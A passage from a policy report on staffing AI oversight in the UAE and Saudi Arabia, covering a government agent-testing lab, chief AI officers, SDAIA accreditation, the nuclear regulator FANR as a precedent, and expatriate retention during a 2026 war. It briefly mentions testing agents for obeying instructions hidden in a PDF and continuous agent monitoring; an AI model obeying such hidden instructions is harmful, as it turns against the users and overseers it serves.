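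Individual emirates also have their own plans. Abu Dhabi had more than 100 AI applications in use by February 2026 and was developing a pipeline of more than 200, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026). Dubai is assessing hundreds of possible uses for AI agents across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

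Thorough testing of the federal programme might still be feasible. The federal government has 1,633 digital services, according to the Dubai Media Office. Converting half of them in two years means about 820 services, or eight a week. If the lab had 50 technical staff working on nothing else, they could spend 27 person-days on each service. Some services will need several agents, and the 50% target also covers internal operations, so the time available for each agent would be lower. But the lab could still have people examine the agents that audit taxes or award contracts, and leave the simple ones to software.

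Time for testing may be harder to find than staff. The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new system. The published criteria also include understanding AI and mastering its tools, but not finding faults before launch. A minister who delays an AI tax agent for a month because of a worrying test result would therefore risk a worse assessment than one who launches on time and happens to avoid serious problems.

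The government opened a second lab in October 2026, which may add to the confusion. This lab helps ministries develop public services that use AI agents, and it also approves them. Al Bayan reports that it checks whether the services are ready and whether the public finds them easy to use. The lab belongs to the national committee in charge of the 50% plan, and the committee's chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, has to meet the plan's target. Al Bayan's account does not mention the national testing lab, so a service might be able to launch with the second lab's approval but without a security certificate. Requiring the certificate before approval would be a simple way to prevent this.

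Some checking will continue after launch. Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the agents, and that AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously. This monitoring could catch failures that appear only in real use. Faisal doesn't say how many reviewers there will be, and they would probably come from the same small pool of people as the lab's testers.

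### Chief AI officers

Each department needs someone to decide which agents to send to the lab and what to do when one fails. The obvious candidates are the chief AI officers, who oversee their organisations' use of AI and deal with its risks. The UAE has more than fifty of them, including 22 in Dubai, according to *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

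Ray and colleagues found that the officers' actual authority varies and called for more clarity about their decision-making power. An officer who can stop a launch could act on the lab's findings, but one who can only advise might be overruled by a director general with a deadline. The officers would also be very busy. If government bodies supplied 10,000 of the lab's agents each year, fifty officers would each be responsible for about 200.

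Industry partners and foreign universities designed the officers' training and help to deliver it. Google supported the study and also works with the UAE on AI training, which makes the study's criticism of the UAE's weak independent oversight more notable. Suppliers will also help to train the wider federal workforce. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists nine of them, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Inception42.

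These companies know their products better than anyone else, but a supplier has little reason to teach customers how to find serious faults in its product or when to stop using it. The lab could teach that part of the course with anonymised examples of agents that failed its tests.

### SDAIA's accreditation of AI companies

Saudi Arabia's closest equivalent is an accreditation scheme run by SDAIA. By December 2025, more than 50 Saudi AI companies had received certificates for developing AI products in priority sectors, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world in AI sector* (2025). SDAIA also awards ethics badges to raise awareness and encourage organisations to follow international standards.

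Saudi Gazette's account does not explain what the assessors check. They might run a company's product and try to break it, or they might only audit its paperwork. A paperwork audit would be easier to staff but would miss most of the faults the Emirati lab looks for, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a PDF.

SDAIA issued about 50 certificates, so it could have examined each company closely. In a year, a team of ten could have spent more than 40 person-days on each one. The Emirati lab can't spend nearly that long on each assessment at its planned volume, though it has at least published the areas it tests.

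SDAIA has a conflict of interest much like the Council's, since it regulates AI, develops it and promotes the industry. A large number of accredited companies makes the kingdom's AI sector look strong, so SDAIA has some incentive to be lenient in accrediting them. If it published its criteria and the number of applicants it rejected, outsiders could judge how demanding the scheme is.

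## How the UAE staffed its nuclear regulator

The UAE has already built one technical oversight body in a field where it had very few experts. The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) licenses and inspects the Barakah nuclear power plant, whose four reactors supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. A federal law created FANR in September 2009, when the UAE had no nuclear power industry. Today almost four-fifths of FANR's staff are Emirati, and the agency has had an Emirati head since June 2026.

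### The first leaders and staff

Work on the UAE's nuclear regulator began before the law that established it. An Abu Dhabi government office developed both the regulator and the future owner of the plant, according to the UAE Government's *National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010). William Travers joined the effort in 2008 and became the first director general of the regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). He had been executive director for operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then an adviser at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013).

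His deputy for operations was Christer Viktorsson, a Swedish-Finnish physicist who had been second in command at Sweden's nuclear safety authority and had worked at the IAEA. Viktorsson left in 2013 and returned in June 2015 as director general, according to WAM's *FANR board appoints new director general* (2015).

These two foreigners ran FANR for almost 17 years, but neither could license a reactor. The nuclear law reserves that decision for FANR's board, whose members must all be UAE nationals. The director general reviews each application and makes a recommendation. The board also appointed the first two directors general.

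FANR had about 100 employees by August 2010 and was still recruiting what the government called a "core team of experienced international technical personnel". Most of its senior staff came from countries with long-established nuclear regulators. It also took over radiation protection specialists from an older UAE body, hired others already working in the country, and recruited young Emiratis for training.

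### Contractors and foreign regulators

In December 2010 the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state-owned company behind Barakah, applied for a licence to build the first reactors. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) reports that FANR handled the application with only 27 people in its nuclear safety department. Three groups of technical support firms supplied about 18 person-years of work, half of the review's total of about 36.

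Senior FANR staff checked the contractors' work, and FANR remained responsible for the final safety reports. Bidders had to declare conflicts of interest. FANR also created the post of chief scientist, who had no department to manage. When experts strongly disagreed, the chief scientist would investigate and propose a solution. The IAEA's reviewers wanted FANR to be an "intelligent customer", meaning one that knows enough to judge the advice it buys.

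The support firms also drafted regulations and review procedures, and took part in inspections until enough Emiratis were trained to replace them.

Foreign regulators helped FANR under formal agreements. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety signed one in May 2010 that covered training, research, advice and information sharing. The NRC followed in August 2010 and Finland's regulator in November 2011. FANR also planned to use South Korea's assessment of the reactor, after deciding which parts it could accept and which it needed to review again. FANR's regulations drew heavily on IAEA and American ones. Because Korean rules resemble American ones, choosing a Korean reactor made it much easier for FANR to write a full set of regulations quickly.

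### Outside reviews

In December 2011, 13 senior regulators from 12 countries spent ten days examining FANR for the IAEA. They compared its work with the IAEA's safety standards, interviewed staff at FANR and ENEC, and watched inspections at a medical and an industrial site.

FANR had 128 employees and many vacancies. The reviewers thought it had enough people for its current work, provided the contractors stayed. They saw hiring experienced expatriates as a temporary solution, but called the high proportion of expatriates "also a vulnerability" and warned against depending too much on a few key individuals. They recommended a long-term target for Emirati staff at every level, but did not want FANR to replace all its foreign staff, because access to foreign expertise was valuable in itself.

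They also asked whether FANR could grow fast enough to keep up with ENEC's timetable, and how people would react if FANR caused a delay. FANR's managers assured them that safety would come first. The first reactor was due to start commercial operation in May 2017 but did not do so until April 2021. Whatever its causes, the delay gave FANR's trainees almost four more years to learn.

A second team, with the same leader, returned in early 2015 and found that the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 earlier findings (IAEA (2015)). In 2011 the reviewers had asked for a national policy on radioactive waste "in the shortest timeframe", and the 2015 team repeated the request. The government also still had to finish a system of fines to strengthen FANR's enforcement powers.

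The IAEA describes these missions as peer reviews, not inspections or audits. A government has to invite them and can ignore their advice. They are still useful because the reviewers know the work, write down specific faults and may return to check on those faults.

The UAE has invited many such teams. The UAE Mission to the IAEA's *UAE Hosts IAEA Occupational Radiation Protection Appraisal Service mission* (2015) reports six reviews since 2011. A nuclear security review followed in 2016, and a 2018 review of the whole nuclear programme produced ten recommendations and seven suggestions, according to Technical Review Middle East's *IAEA reviews the UAE's nuclear development*.

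In November 2026, the latest review team examined how FANR learns from events at Barakah. Al Bayan carried the state news agency's account, which lists several strengths and then mentions work on staff qualification requirements. The wording leaves unclear whether the reviewers praised this work or asked for more of it.

### Staff numbers since 2010

The table's first complete breakdown by nationality comes from figures that FANR gave an IAEA conference in April 2016, as reported by the journalist Corrina Thomson. Later rows use FANR's annual reports for 2018 and 2022, as summarised by Emirates 24|7 and in Trends MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*. They also use a press briefing covered in Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). From 2018 on, the numbers of Emiratis and foreigners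 are calculated from the published percentages.

| Date | All staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | about 100 | – | – | – |
| September 2011 | 128 | – | – | – |
| April 2016 | 202 | 62% | 125 | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | about 159 | about 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | about 184 | about 64 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | about 194 | about 51 |

FANR gained about 69 Emiratis in just under ten years, or about seven a year. Until 2018, the number of foreigners also rose slightly, but Emirati staff grew faster. Since then, the total number of staff has hardly changed, so FANR has added Emiratis at about the same rate as foreigners have left.

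FANR recruited 32 Emiratis in 2018 and 22 in 2022. But the number of Emirati employees rose by only seven or eight between September 2021 and the end of 2022, so most of the 22 recruits probably replaced people who had left. Viktorsson said in Khaleej Times' *Young Emirati experts ensure future of nuclear energy sector* (2022) that FANR had programmes to retain its experts because "we can't easily hire them from outside". A new AI evaluator should expect to lose staff at a similar rate, or faster if they can move to a frontier developer.

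### Who holds the senior technical jobs

The Emirati share of all staff is a poor guide to who makes the difficult technical judgements, because it includes administrators. In 2016 Emiratis held 83% of administrative jobs but only 57% (83 of 146) of jobs in operations, the branch responsible for safety and security.

A later count shows a similar gap. *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy* (Viktorsson, 2021) reports that Emiratis made up 72% of the regulator's more than 245 employees, or roughly 176 people. Only 79 of them specialised in nuclear safety, security, non-proliferation or radiation safety.

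He also wrote that 43% of Emiratis held a "leadership position". He probably meant that Emiratis held 43% of the leadership posts, because the literal reading would mean an implausible 76 or so Emirati leaders in an organisation of 245. If so, 12 years after FANR was founded, foreigners made up 28% of its staff but held 57% of those posts.

Emiratis have probably taken on more of the technical work since then. At the February 2026 briefing, FANR reported that 73% of its Emirati employees, or about 141 people, had technical roles and that 78% of its nuclear inspectors were Emirati. The 141 may not be comparable with Viktorsson's 79, because FANR's "technical roles" may be a broader category. An inspector may also be quite junior, and none of these figures shows who approves a safety assessment.

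The UAE appointed Hamad Al Kaabi, an Emirati, as FANR's director general on 7 June 2026. He has two degrees in nuclear engineering from Purdue University in the United States and had represented the UAE at the IAEA since 2008, according to Zawya's *UAE President issues a federal decree appointing Director General*. He had also sat on FANR's board since 2009. He did not rise through FANR's technical staff, so his appointment doesn't show how long it takes a graduate recruit to become head of the regulator.

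### How FANR trains its staff

The government started with scholarships. By late 2011 it was supporting 166 students in the UAE and abroad, each of whom had to work for the regulator, FANR, or the nuclear company, ENEC, for five years after finishing. Graduates could choose between the two on comparable terms, subject to vacancies. The IAEA's reviewers called this good practice because it kept ENEC from taking all the best people with higher pay.

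In 2016 FANR added a one-year course for new Emirati graduates in engineering and science. Trainees learn the basics of nuclear engineering, radiation safety and regulation, and rotate through several of FANR's technical departments. The third class, which started in 2018, had seven graduates and brought the total to 24, according to Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme*. That class also toured nuclear and radiation facilities in France.

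Inspectors have their own qualification programme, which qualified 14 people in 2021, bringing the total to more than 80. By February 2026 the total was over 90, so growth has slowed a lot. Not all of these inspectors work on reactors, as they also cover hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive material.

FANR employees do some of their training with Nawah, which operates the Barakah plant and which FANR regulates. In March 2022 eight employees completed a 25-week Nawah course on the plant and its systems. Others have studied at the Korean regulator and at universities in Britain, South Korea and the UAE. One engineer joined an IAEA training programme for nuclear inspectors in Vienna.

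Much of the rest of the training is supervised work. From the start, FANR made its senior foreign staff responsible for both doing the regulator's current work and training and mentoring Emiratis. FANR's chairman wrote in the 2018 annual report that Emirati professionals were working "side by side" with foreign experts. An expert may take longer to review a safety report with a trainee, but the trainee learns how the expert reached a judgement, which is hard to teach in a course.

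FANR spent 282.9 million dirhams (about $77 million) in 2016, including 25.2 million dirhams on its education and training department, according to Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator's workforce*. The total is close to IFP's $84 million estimate for an equipped CAISI.

### Licensing and inspecting Barakah

FANR approved Barakah in stages. It licensed the choice of site in February 2010 and site preparation that July. It licensed construction of the first two reactors in 2012, and ENEC applied to operate them in 2015. At each stage ENEC had to submit evidence of safety, and FANR could refuse to let it continue.

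ENEC and its contractors did most of the physical testing. The construction licence required ENEC to test important safety equipment, explain which procedures it would use and report the results. FANR then reviewed the technical basis and inspected samples of the evidence. Grant (2017), in *The role of FANR in the quality assurance of supply*, a presentation on these inspections, summed up the approach as "Trust, but verify!" Inspectors checked whether the finished plant matched its safety analysis and whether the operator's staff were competent.

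In 2016, FANR had five inspectors based permanently at Barakah and sent others from headquarters. It also inspected suppliers abroad. After cases of counterfeit and fraudulent parts in South Korea's nuclear industry, FANR carried out special inspections at Barakah and at the suppliers' sites. By April 2016, it had found no such parts.

Emiratis gradually took over more of this work. FANR issued the third reactor's operating licence in June 2022, after its team had reviewed a 14,000-page application and carried out 120 inspections. Emiratis made up 70% of the team, but FANR did not say how many of them led parts of the review.

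The plant still requires a lot of oversight. FANR carried out 36 inspections there in 2025, which took almost 1,300 person-days, or about six people working full-time for the year. By comparison, METR's review of Anthropic took about 140 person-days.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Regulating nuclear power and overseeing AI have enough in common to make FANR a useful precedent. Nuclear safety is a hard technical subject, and the UAE began with money, few experts and a state-owned company that wanted to move quickly. The government hired experienced foreigners, paid for years of training and let outsiders examine the results, all of which it could also do for AI.

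The biggest difference between overseeing nuclear power and overseeing AI is how fast AI changes. Barakah's four reactors share one design, so an engineer who learned about the first could use most of that knowledge on the fourth, years later. A student who began a nuclear degree in 2010 would have found the same design under construction after graduating. In AI, a test that evaluators use can become useless within a year.

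FANR also had more existing work to draw on than an AI evaluator would. South Korea had already licensed the reactor design, and the IAEA had detailed safety standards that UAE law required FANR to take into account. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator would be AISI's or CAISI's results for the same model. But those bodies publish only some of their findings, and a developer may change a model or its safeguards after the test.

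FANR has one main site to oversee. An AI evaluator would have to oversee several domestic developers, a growing number of foreign ones and perhaps tens of thousands of government AI agents, so it could not station five people at each.

Experienced staff would also be harder to find for AI oversight. Viktorsson had worked in nuclear regulation and safety for more than 35 years when he became director general. Governments have tested frontier models only since 2023, so no candidate could have a comparable record.

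The last difference is legal, and the UAE could narrow it. Nobody may build or run a reactor in the country without a licence from FANR. Its inspectors may enter a site at any time, and the operator must hand over any information FANR needs, including suppliers' trade secrets. The UAE's AI lab has announced no comparable powers. The UAE cannot send inspectors into OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, but it could require Emirati customers to obtain certain test results and access from a developer before using its model. FANR reached foreign suppliers in much the same way, through the Emirati company that bought from them.

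### What an AI evaluator could copy

The most useful lesson is to keep the regulator separate from the bodies that promote the technology. FANR has no legal connection with any body that promotes nuclear power, and its board members may not take part in the activities it regulates. The Cyber Security Council, by contrast, governs the AI testing lab and has helped to develop an AI model. Moving the lab to a separate authority would require a new law but very few new experts.

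FANR's use of contractors would also work well for AI oversight. A small group of capable employees could divide a model's evaluation among outside firms, check their work and write the conclusions. Like FANR, the evaluator could let developers run many of the tests and examine a sample itself. This would require fewer staff and less computing power, but it would work only if developers had to provide the raw transcripts and access to the model.

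The scholarship scheme needs little change. The government could require sponsored students to return, as ADNOC does, and offer the same pay at the evaluator as at state-backed AI companies. The courses would have to teach skills that stay useful as models change, such as experimental design, statistics and computer security.

FANR grew to about 100 staff within two years of Travers's arrival and licensed the first construction about two years after that. If that record is a rough guide, an AI evaluator of 50 people under foreign leaders could plausibly be working within two or three years, and it could start testing open models much sooner.

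Training Emiratis for the technical jobs would take longer. FANR had 83 Emiratis in its operations branch after six and a half years, or almost 13 a year. At that rate, an evaluator would have 50 Emiratis after about four years. The rate is probably too optimistic, because FANR inherited some specialists and the branch may include support staff. Since 2016 FANR has added about seven Emiratis a year, and if 73% of them were technical, reaching 50 technical staff would take about ten years. A reasonable estimate for building a mostly Emirati technical staff is therefore four to ten years, and many of the Emiratis would still be junior. If FANR is a guide, foreigners might still hold half the senior posts after 12 years.

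The IAEA's reviewers advised FANR to keep some foreign experts permanently, so the government need not treat continued reliance on them as a failure. The case for keeping them is stronger in AI, where knowledge from abroad goes out of date faster. But an evaluator that relied on them for a decade or more would have to keep them in the country and decide which secrets to share with them.

Outside review would be the easiest part to copy. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, but the UAE could invite experienced evaluators from several countries to spend ten days at its AI testing lab, interviewing staff without managers present and repeating some tests. The government should promise in advance to publish the reviewers' report. FANR's reviewers returned after three years, but the lab would need a second visit within a year because by then it would be testing very different models.

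## The 2026 Iran war and dependence on expatriates

If FANR's experience is a guide, an AI evaluator in the Gulf would need foreign experts for a decade or more. The war that began on 28 February 2026 is some evidence of whether it could keep them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states.

Expatriates make up 89% of the UAE's population, according to Ray and colleagues, whose study had Google's support. Saudi Arabia has far more expatriates, but its 16.4 million make up slightly less than half of its residents, according to Al Majalla's *Foreign workers in the Gulf pay the price of war*. Foreigners' share of the private-sector workforce in the Gulf ranges from 78% in Oman to 99% in Qatar, according to Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. An evaluator that hired only citizens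 would therefore still rely on foreigners at its contractors and computing suppliers.

### Many arrivals, few specialists

The UAE had a net gain from migration of 4.40 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, second only to Luxembourg, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Saudi Arabia came fourth with 1.77. Both figures were slightly higher than the 4.1 and 1.61 in the previous edition, as reported in Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race*.

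Yet Ray and colleagues report that the UAE ranked 22nd of 24 countries for the concentration of AI talent. They attribute the ranking to Stanford, but their footnote cites a UAE government strategy, so the ranking is hard to check. Stanford's newest figures also suggest a low concentration, since neither Gulf state is among the top 15 countries and the 15th has only 0.95%.

The table combines Stanford's LinkedIn figures with its count of leading AI authors and inventors, which comes from the data company Zeki. The Saudi figure per 100,000 people is this reference's estimate.

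| Measure, 2025 | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net AI migration per 10,000 LinkedIn members | 4.40 | 1.77 | United States 1.22 |
| AI workers as a share of LinkedIn members | below 0.95% | below 0.95% | Israel 2.10% |
| Growth in that share since 2019 | 121% | 113% | India 120% |
| Top AI authors and inventors | 3,090 | 3,430 | Singapore 6,610 |
| The same, per 100,000 people | 28.4 | about 10 | Singapore 109.5 |

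A country can attract many AI workers and still have few if it started with very few. The share of the UAE's LinkedIn members who work in AI more than doubled in six years, but it must have been below 0.43% in 2019. At 4.40 AI workers per 10,000 members a year, migration alone would take about 26 years to raise the share from 0.95% to Israel's present level if the UAE's LinkedIn membership stayed the same size. The membership probably grows with the population, though, and new members who don't work in AI lower the share.

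Net figures also don't show turnover. A gain of four people could mean that five arrived and one left, or that 40 arrived and 36 left. The second case would be much harder for an evaluator, which would constantly be training replacements.

Zeki's count is closer to what an evaluator needs, since it covers people who have produced research, datasets or models. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the lowest totals of the 21 countries that Stanford HAI charts, although the UAE has slightly more of these people per capita than France and Italy. Roughly 1,000 of those counted in the UAE and 1,300 in Saudi Arabia hold PhDs. Saudi Arabia has the highest share of specialists in security, privacy and cryptography, at 15%, or about 500 people, some of whom would be good candidates for testing models.

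Few such people move to either country. Stanford reports average net gains of 2.6 for the UAE and 3.1 for Saudi Arabia. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean net gains of about 31 and 37 people over the year. An evaluator with 50 technical posts would need more people than either country's net gain for the year.

Highly skilled workers in general are much easier to attract. The UAE drew nearly 194,000 of them, according to BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), and Saudi Arabia had the highest retention ratio of any major destination. But the number of AI specialists moving between countries fell by 12% worldwide in 2025, according to BCG, so recruiters were competing for fewer people even before the war.

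### The estimate of 30,000 Britons

The most widely quoted figure for wartime departures is for British residents. The New Arab's *One in eight Britons left UAE amid Iran war* (2026) reports that about 30,000 of them, or 10% to 15% of the long-term British population, were outside the UAE by early April.

The number comes from official estimates that the Financial Times obtained. The National (2026) points out that the number does not separate people who fled from those who had travelled for Eid al-Fitr or the school spring break, which began a week early. It also includes people who always planned to return. "One in eight" matches 30,000 divided by the 240,000 Britons in the UAE before the war, but the 240,000 includes tourists.

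The estimate therefore shows roughly how many British residents were abroad at one moment. It does not show that 30,000 people had emigrated, and without a figure for an ordinary holiday period to compare it with, it cannot show how many had left because of the war.

Britons may also have left more readily than other foreigners. *The Iran War and the Noncitizen Question in the GCC* (Siddiqui, 2026), a policy brief from a research programme on Gulf migration, reports that the British government arranged evacuation flights, while India, which sends more migrants to the Gulf than any other country, did not. Many low-paid workers could not afford to leave at all.

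### Who came back

No comparable later estimate exists for British residents, so the evidence on their return is mostly anecdotal. Bloomberg's *Dubai's Bankers, Traders Return to City Contending With War* (2026) reports that many bankers and traders were coming back to Dubai in early May when phones sounded the first missile alerts since the April ceasefire. Gulf News' *Re-enrolling children to reopening businesses, residents are rebuilding their Dubai lives* describes a mother who had taken her children to Germany but kept paying their school fees in Dubai, and expected them back in class on 1 September.

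Others may have left for good. Nigel Lea, a security consultant in Dubai, said some professional families were moving to Switzerland, Spain or Portugal, but did not say how many (The New Arab, *Dubai economic model under strain as Iran war shakes confidence*, 2026).

Dubai lost about 61,000 residents in March, or 1.3%, which took its population down to 4.65 million. bne IntelliNews' *Dubai faces expat exodus as war shatters safe-haven reputation* (2026) compared the departures with Hong Kong's loss of professionals during the pandemic, which took years to reverse. Dubai's population, however, recovered in about three months, reaching 4.74 million by the end of June, according to The National's *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war* (2026).

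The same people did not necessarily return, since the total would stay the same if an engineer left and a waiter arrived. The figures also cover only Dubai, while MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the national testing lab are all in Abu Dhabi. The UAE government could get a better answer by using its immigration records to count the skilled residents who left after 28 February and have since given up their visas.

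Even temporary departures could disrupt an evaluator's work. A banker can often work from London for a month, but a tester may not be allowed to take an unreleased model abroad, and may be unable to run a dangerous agent safely outside the isolated environment built for it. An evaluator in the Gulf would need a second secure site, perhaps at a foreign partner's offices, to keep working during another war.

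The British estimate and the population figures don't cover Saudi Arabia, which Iran attacked less heavily. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* links the lighter attacks to the kingdom's more cautious relations with Israel. It also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged conflict could shrink the Saudi economy by about 3% and the UAE's by about 5%. A political economist told The New Arab that skilled workers were turning from Dubai towards Riyadh, but gave no numbers. Saudi Arabia may well have lost fewer foreigners than the UAE, and may even have gained some who left Dubai.

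### The case that the Gulf recovers

Several analysts expected a rebound from the start. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) notes that the Gulf states came through the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and earlier attacks by Iran and its allies with investment intact or stronger. He thinks their advantages in capital, cheap energy and location have survived this war too.

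Early economic data supported this view. The index from S&P Global's monthly survey of purchasing managers fell only from 54.6 in February to 53.2 in March, according to DW's *Facts vs. influencers* (2026), and any reading above 50 indicates growth. In April the International Monetary Fund still expected the UAE and Saudi economies each to grow by more than 3%, according to EnterpriseAM, but it expected Qatar's to shrink by 8.6%.

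Soliman accepts that the earlier shocks were different. None of them involved months of direct missile and drone attacks on Gulf cities, and this time Iran also hit Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Martin Henkelmann, who heads a German-Emirati business council, told DW that the UAE could recover quickly, but only if the war ended soon.

The war did not end quickly. In late August, Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026) described foreign workers as hunkering down "between bouts of war", and in mid-September, *US-Iran conflict* (Hilotin, 2026) reported that the conflict was still causing uncertainty for UAE airlines. Even so, Dubai's population had recovered, and most foreign workers in the Gulf had stayed. This is good evidence that the Gulf can keep a large foreign workforce through a war.

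Total population is weaker evidence about senior specialists. CSIS argues that expatriate executives and engineers gradually reconsider working in the Gulf when airspace closes and drones attack cities, and that institutions slowly lose expertise as a result. CSIS gives no figures for this loss, but population totals could not reveal it. An engineer might stay through the war because of a contract or a child's exams, then decline to renew the contract in 2027.

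### The missing evidence on AI staff

No university, laboratory or AI company in either country appears to have published a count of the AI staff it lost during the war.

The closest evidence concerns new students and startup founders. MBZUAI's intake in August 2026 was about as large as the year before, so the war did not stop students from coming, but that doesn't show whether its researchers stayed. IMI Daily's *How Has the 2026 Iran War Affected the Gulf's Startup Market?* reports that founders remained in the Gulf because they had already raised their money and leaving would be expensive, but a salaried AI researcher has less to lose by moving.

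The general figures don't show how many AI staff left, because AI staff may have been more or less likely to leave than other expatriates. They can find jobs abroad more easily than most, so they might have left sooner. But many earn good salaries and work on projects that they could not continue elsewhere. MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute, KAUST and HUMAIN could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of technical staff who resigned each month since January 2025.

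Figures from before the war would matter because people leave in peacetime too. KAUST's research staff may already have shrunk in 2025, so a fall in 2026 would not necessarily be due to the war. Siddiqui says foreigners commonly study and start their careers in the Gulf, then move to a Western country to obtain citizenship. MBZUAI's first-year retention figures would not reflect many of these departures.

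Reports that early builders of the Falcon model left to found a company in Paris need checking before they are used as evidence that the UAE lost expatriates because of the war. The main question is whether the founders had lived and worked in Abu Dhabi or had contributed to Falcon from Europe. If they had worked from Europe, the UAE would have lost a partnership but no residents. The dates also matter, because departures before 2026 would be ordinary turnover.

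### How visas affect retention

A standard work visa in the Gulf ties a foreigner's residence to one employer. This discourages people from resigning, but someone who loses a job may have to leave the country. Siddiqui found that some employers used the war to pressure staff into accepting pay cuts. The law required the employees' consent, but many felt unable to refuse because they needed their contracts renewed. The same dependence could make an evaluator's staff reluctant to report bad news.

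The UAE has created several alternatives to employer-sponsored visas. A jobseeker visa allows a stay of up to 120 days to look for work, and the Green Visa lets skilled workers sponsor themselves, according to Ray and colleagues. The Golden Visa offers longer residence. People can qualify for it through investment, salary or merit, including honours degrees.

During the war, Golden Visa holders stranded abroad could get help from UAE consulates, while people on ordinary visas had to wait for flights to resume. But the visa provides no income. One woman told Siddiqui that her family had stayed in the UAE without jobs, thanks to Golden Visas and investments, but had discussed leaving because of the rising cost of living.

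Saudi Arabia's premium residency offers more, including healthcare, education and permanent residence, but Siddiqui notes that the kingdom rarely grants it. A foreign engineer in Riyadh therefore has less reason to expect to stay long-term than one in Abu Dhabi.

An Emirati evaluator could sponsor its technical staff for Golden Visas at little cost. That would help keep them in the UAE, but not necessarily at the evaluator, because they could move to G42 without first finding a new sponsor. To keep them, the evaluator would still need to offer competitive pay, interesting work and perhaps a bonus for staying several years.

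Citizenship would be a stronger incentive. The UAE in principle lets exceptionally skilled foreigners naturalise, but the process is opaque and very restrictive. Alexander gives a rare example from AI, Peng Xiao, the Chinese-born chief executive of G42, who gave up his American citizenship and took UAE nationality. He runs one of the most important companies in the country, so his case is weak evidence of an ordinary engineer's chances.

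A few such grants could still help an evaluator that reserved its most sensitive posts for citizens. Naturalising five or six experienced specialists would give it senior staff years before Emirati graduates were ready. Some candidates would refuse if they had to give up an American or European passport.

### Proposals for longer residence

The UAE government started looking for ways to bring professionals back within weeks of the first attacks. The New Arab reported that the government was studying whether to let them keep their tax status after long absences, instead of requiring them to spend 183 days a year in the country. The change would help people who had left temporarily but do little for those who had lost their jobs.

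Siddiqui's brief, published in May, proposes broader changes for skilled workers across the Gulf:

- People whose skilled-worker visas date from 2023 to 2026 could stay for 12 months after they expire while looking for another job.
- Foreigners with five to ten years of continuous skilled residence could get a five-year renewable visa without a sponsor, if they could support themselves.
- Skilled workers who lost jobs or pay because of the war would receive temporary unemployment support. The UAE already has an unemployment insurance scheme.

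The grace period would probably help an evaluator most in the short term. If a startup or a foreign company closed its Gulf office during a war, its engineers would have a year to find other work in the country. A state body could use that time to interview them, run security checks and make offers. Under a standard visa, some would have left before the checks finished.

The five-year visa would partly overlap with the UAE's Green Visa, but it would recognise the time people had already spent in the country. If security vetting used a five-year residence rule like AISI's, foreigners could become eligible for sensitive posts and the visa at about the same time. At present, some foreigners' residence permits still depend on their current employer after five years in the country.

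The evidence behind the proposals is fairly thin. Siddiqui interviewed ten people, nine of them foreigners, and all ten still lived in the Gulf. They could explain why they had stayed and what worried them, but people who had left permanently might have given different answers. A safer career, a better laboratory or a foreign passport could matter more to an AI researcher than an extra year to look for work. Before choosing among these reforms, the two governments should interview researchers and engineers who left.

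## Foreign experts in sensitive Gulf posts, and whether they could be trusted

Some of the foreign specialists a Gulf evaluator needs would work directly for the host government. Others would be secondees, experts on fixed-term loan from a foreign government, regulator, university or company. Both groups might handle unreleased models and unpatched software flaws.

Whether foreign experts can be trusted in sensitive posts depends on whether they can serve the host country well, whether they can report findings that powerful people there would rather not hear, and whose interests they serve when those of the host, their home country and a future employer conflict. The Gulf states have experience with all three questions in central banking, financial regulation and intelligence.

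### The foreign governors of the Saudi central bank

Foreigners ran the Saudi central bank, SAMA, for its first 22 years. George Blowers, an American, became governor in August 1952, and another American, Ralph Standish, followed in 1954. Anwar Ali, a Pakistani economist, held the post from 1958 to 1974, according to Argaam's *Who led SAMA since establishment?*. Ali had directed the International Monetary Fund's Middle East department.

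These governors built basic institutions. Under Standish, the bank opened branches in Dammam, Taif and Riyadh. In 1954 it was still issuing "pilgrim receipts" worth five and ten riyals. At the end of 1959, in Ali's second year, a currency law authorised official paper money. Argaam describes that law as still in force.

Ali's 16 years in office are good evidence that a foreigner in a sensitive job can keep a Gulf government's confidence, since the kingdom could have replaced him at any time. More recently, William Travers and Christer Viktorsson led the UAE's nuclear regulator for almost 17 years between them. Long service does not prove that a governor made good decisions.

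A government can more easily trust a foreigner to run its central bank than to evaluate AI, though. A government and its central banker usually both want a sound currency, while an evaluator may have to report that a state company's new model is dangerous. Ali also came from an international organisation with no commercial stake in Saudi policy. Experienced AI evaluators mostly come from developers that want to sell to the Gulf, or from British and American government bodies.

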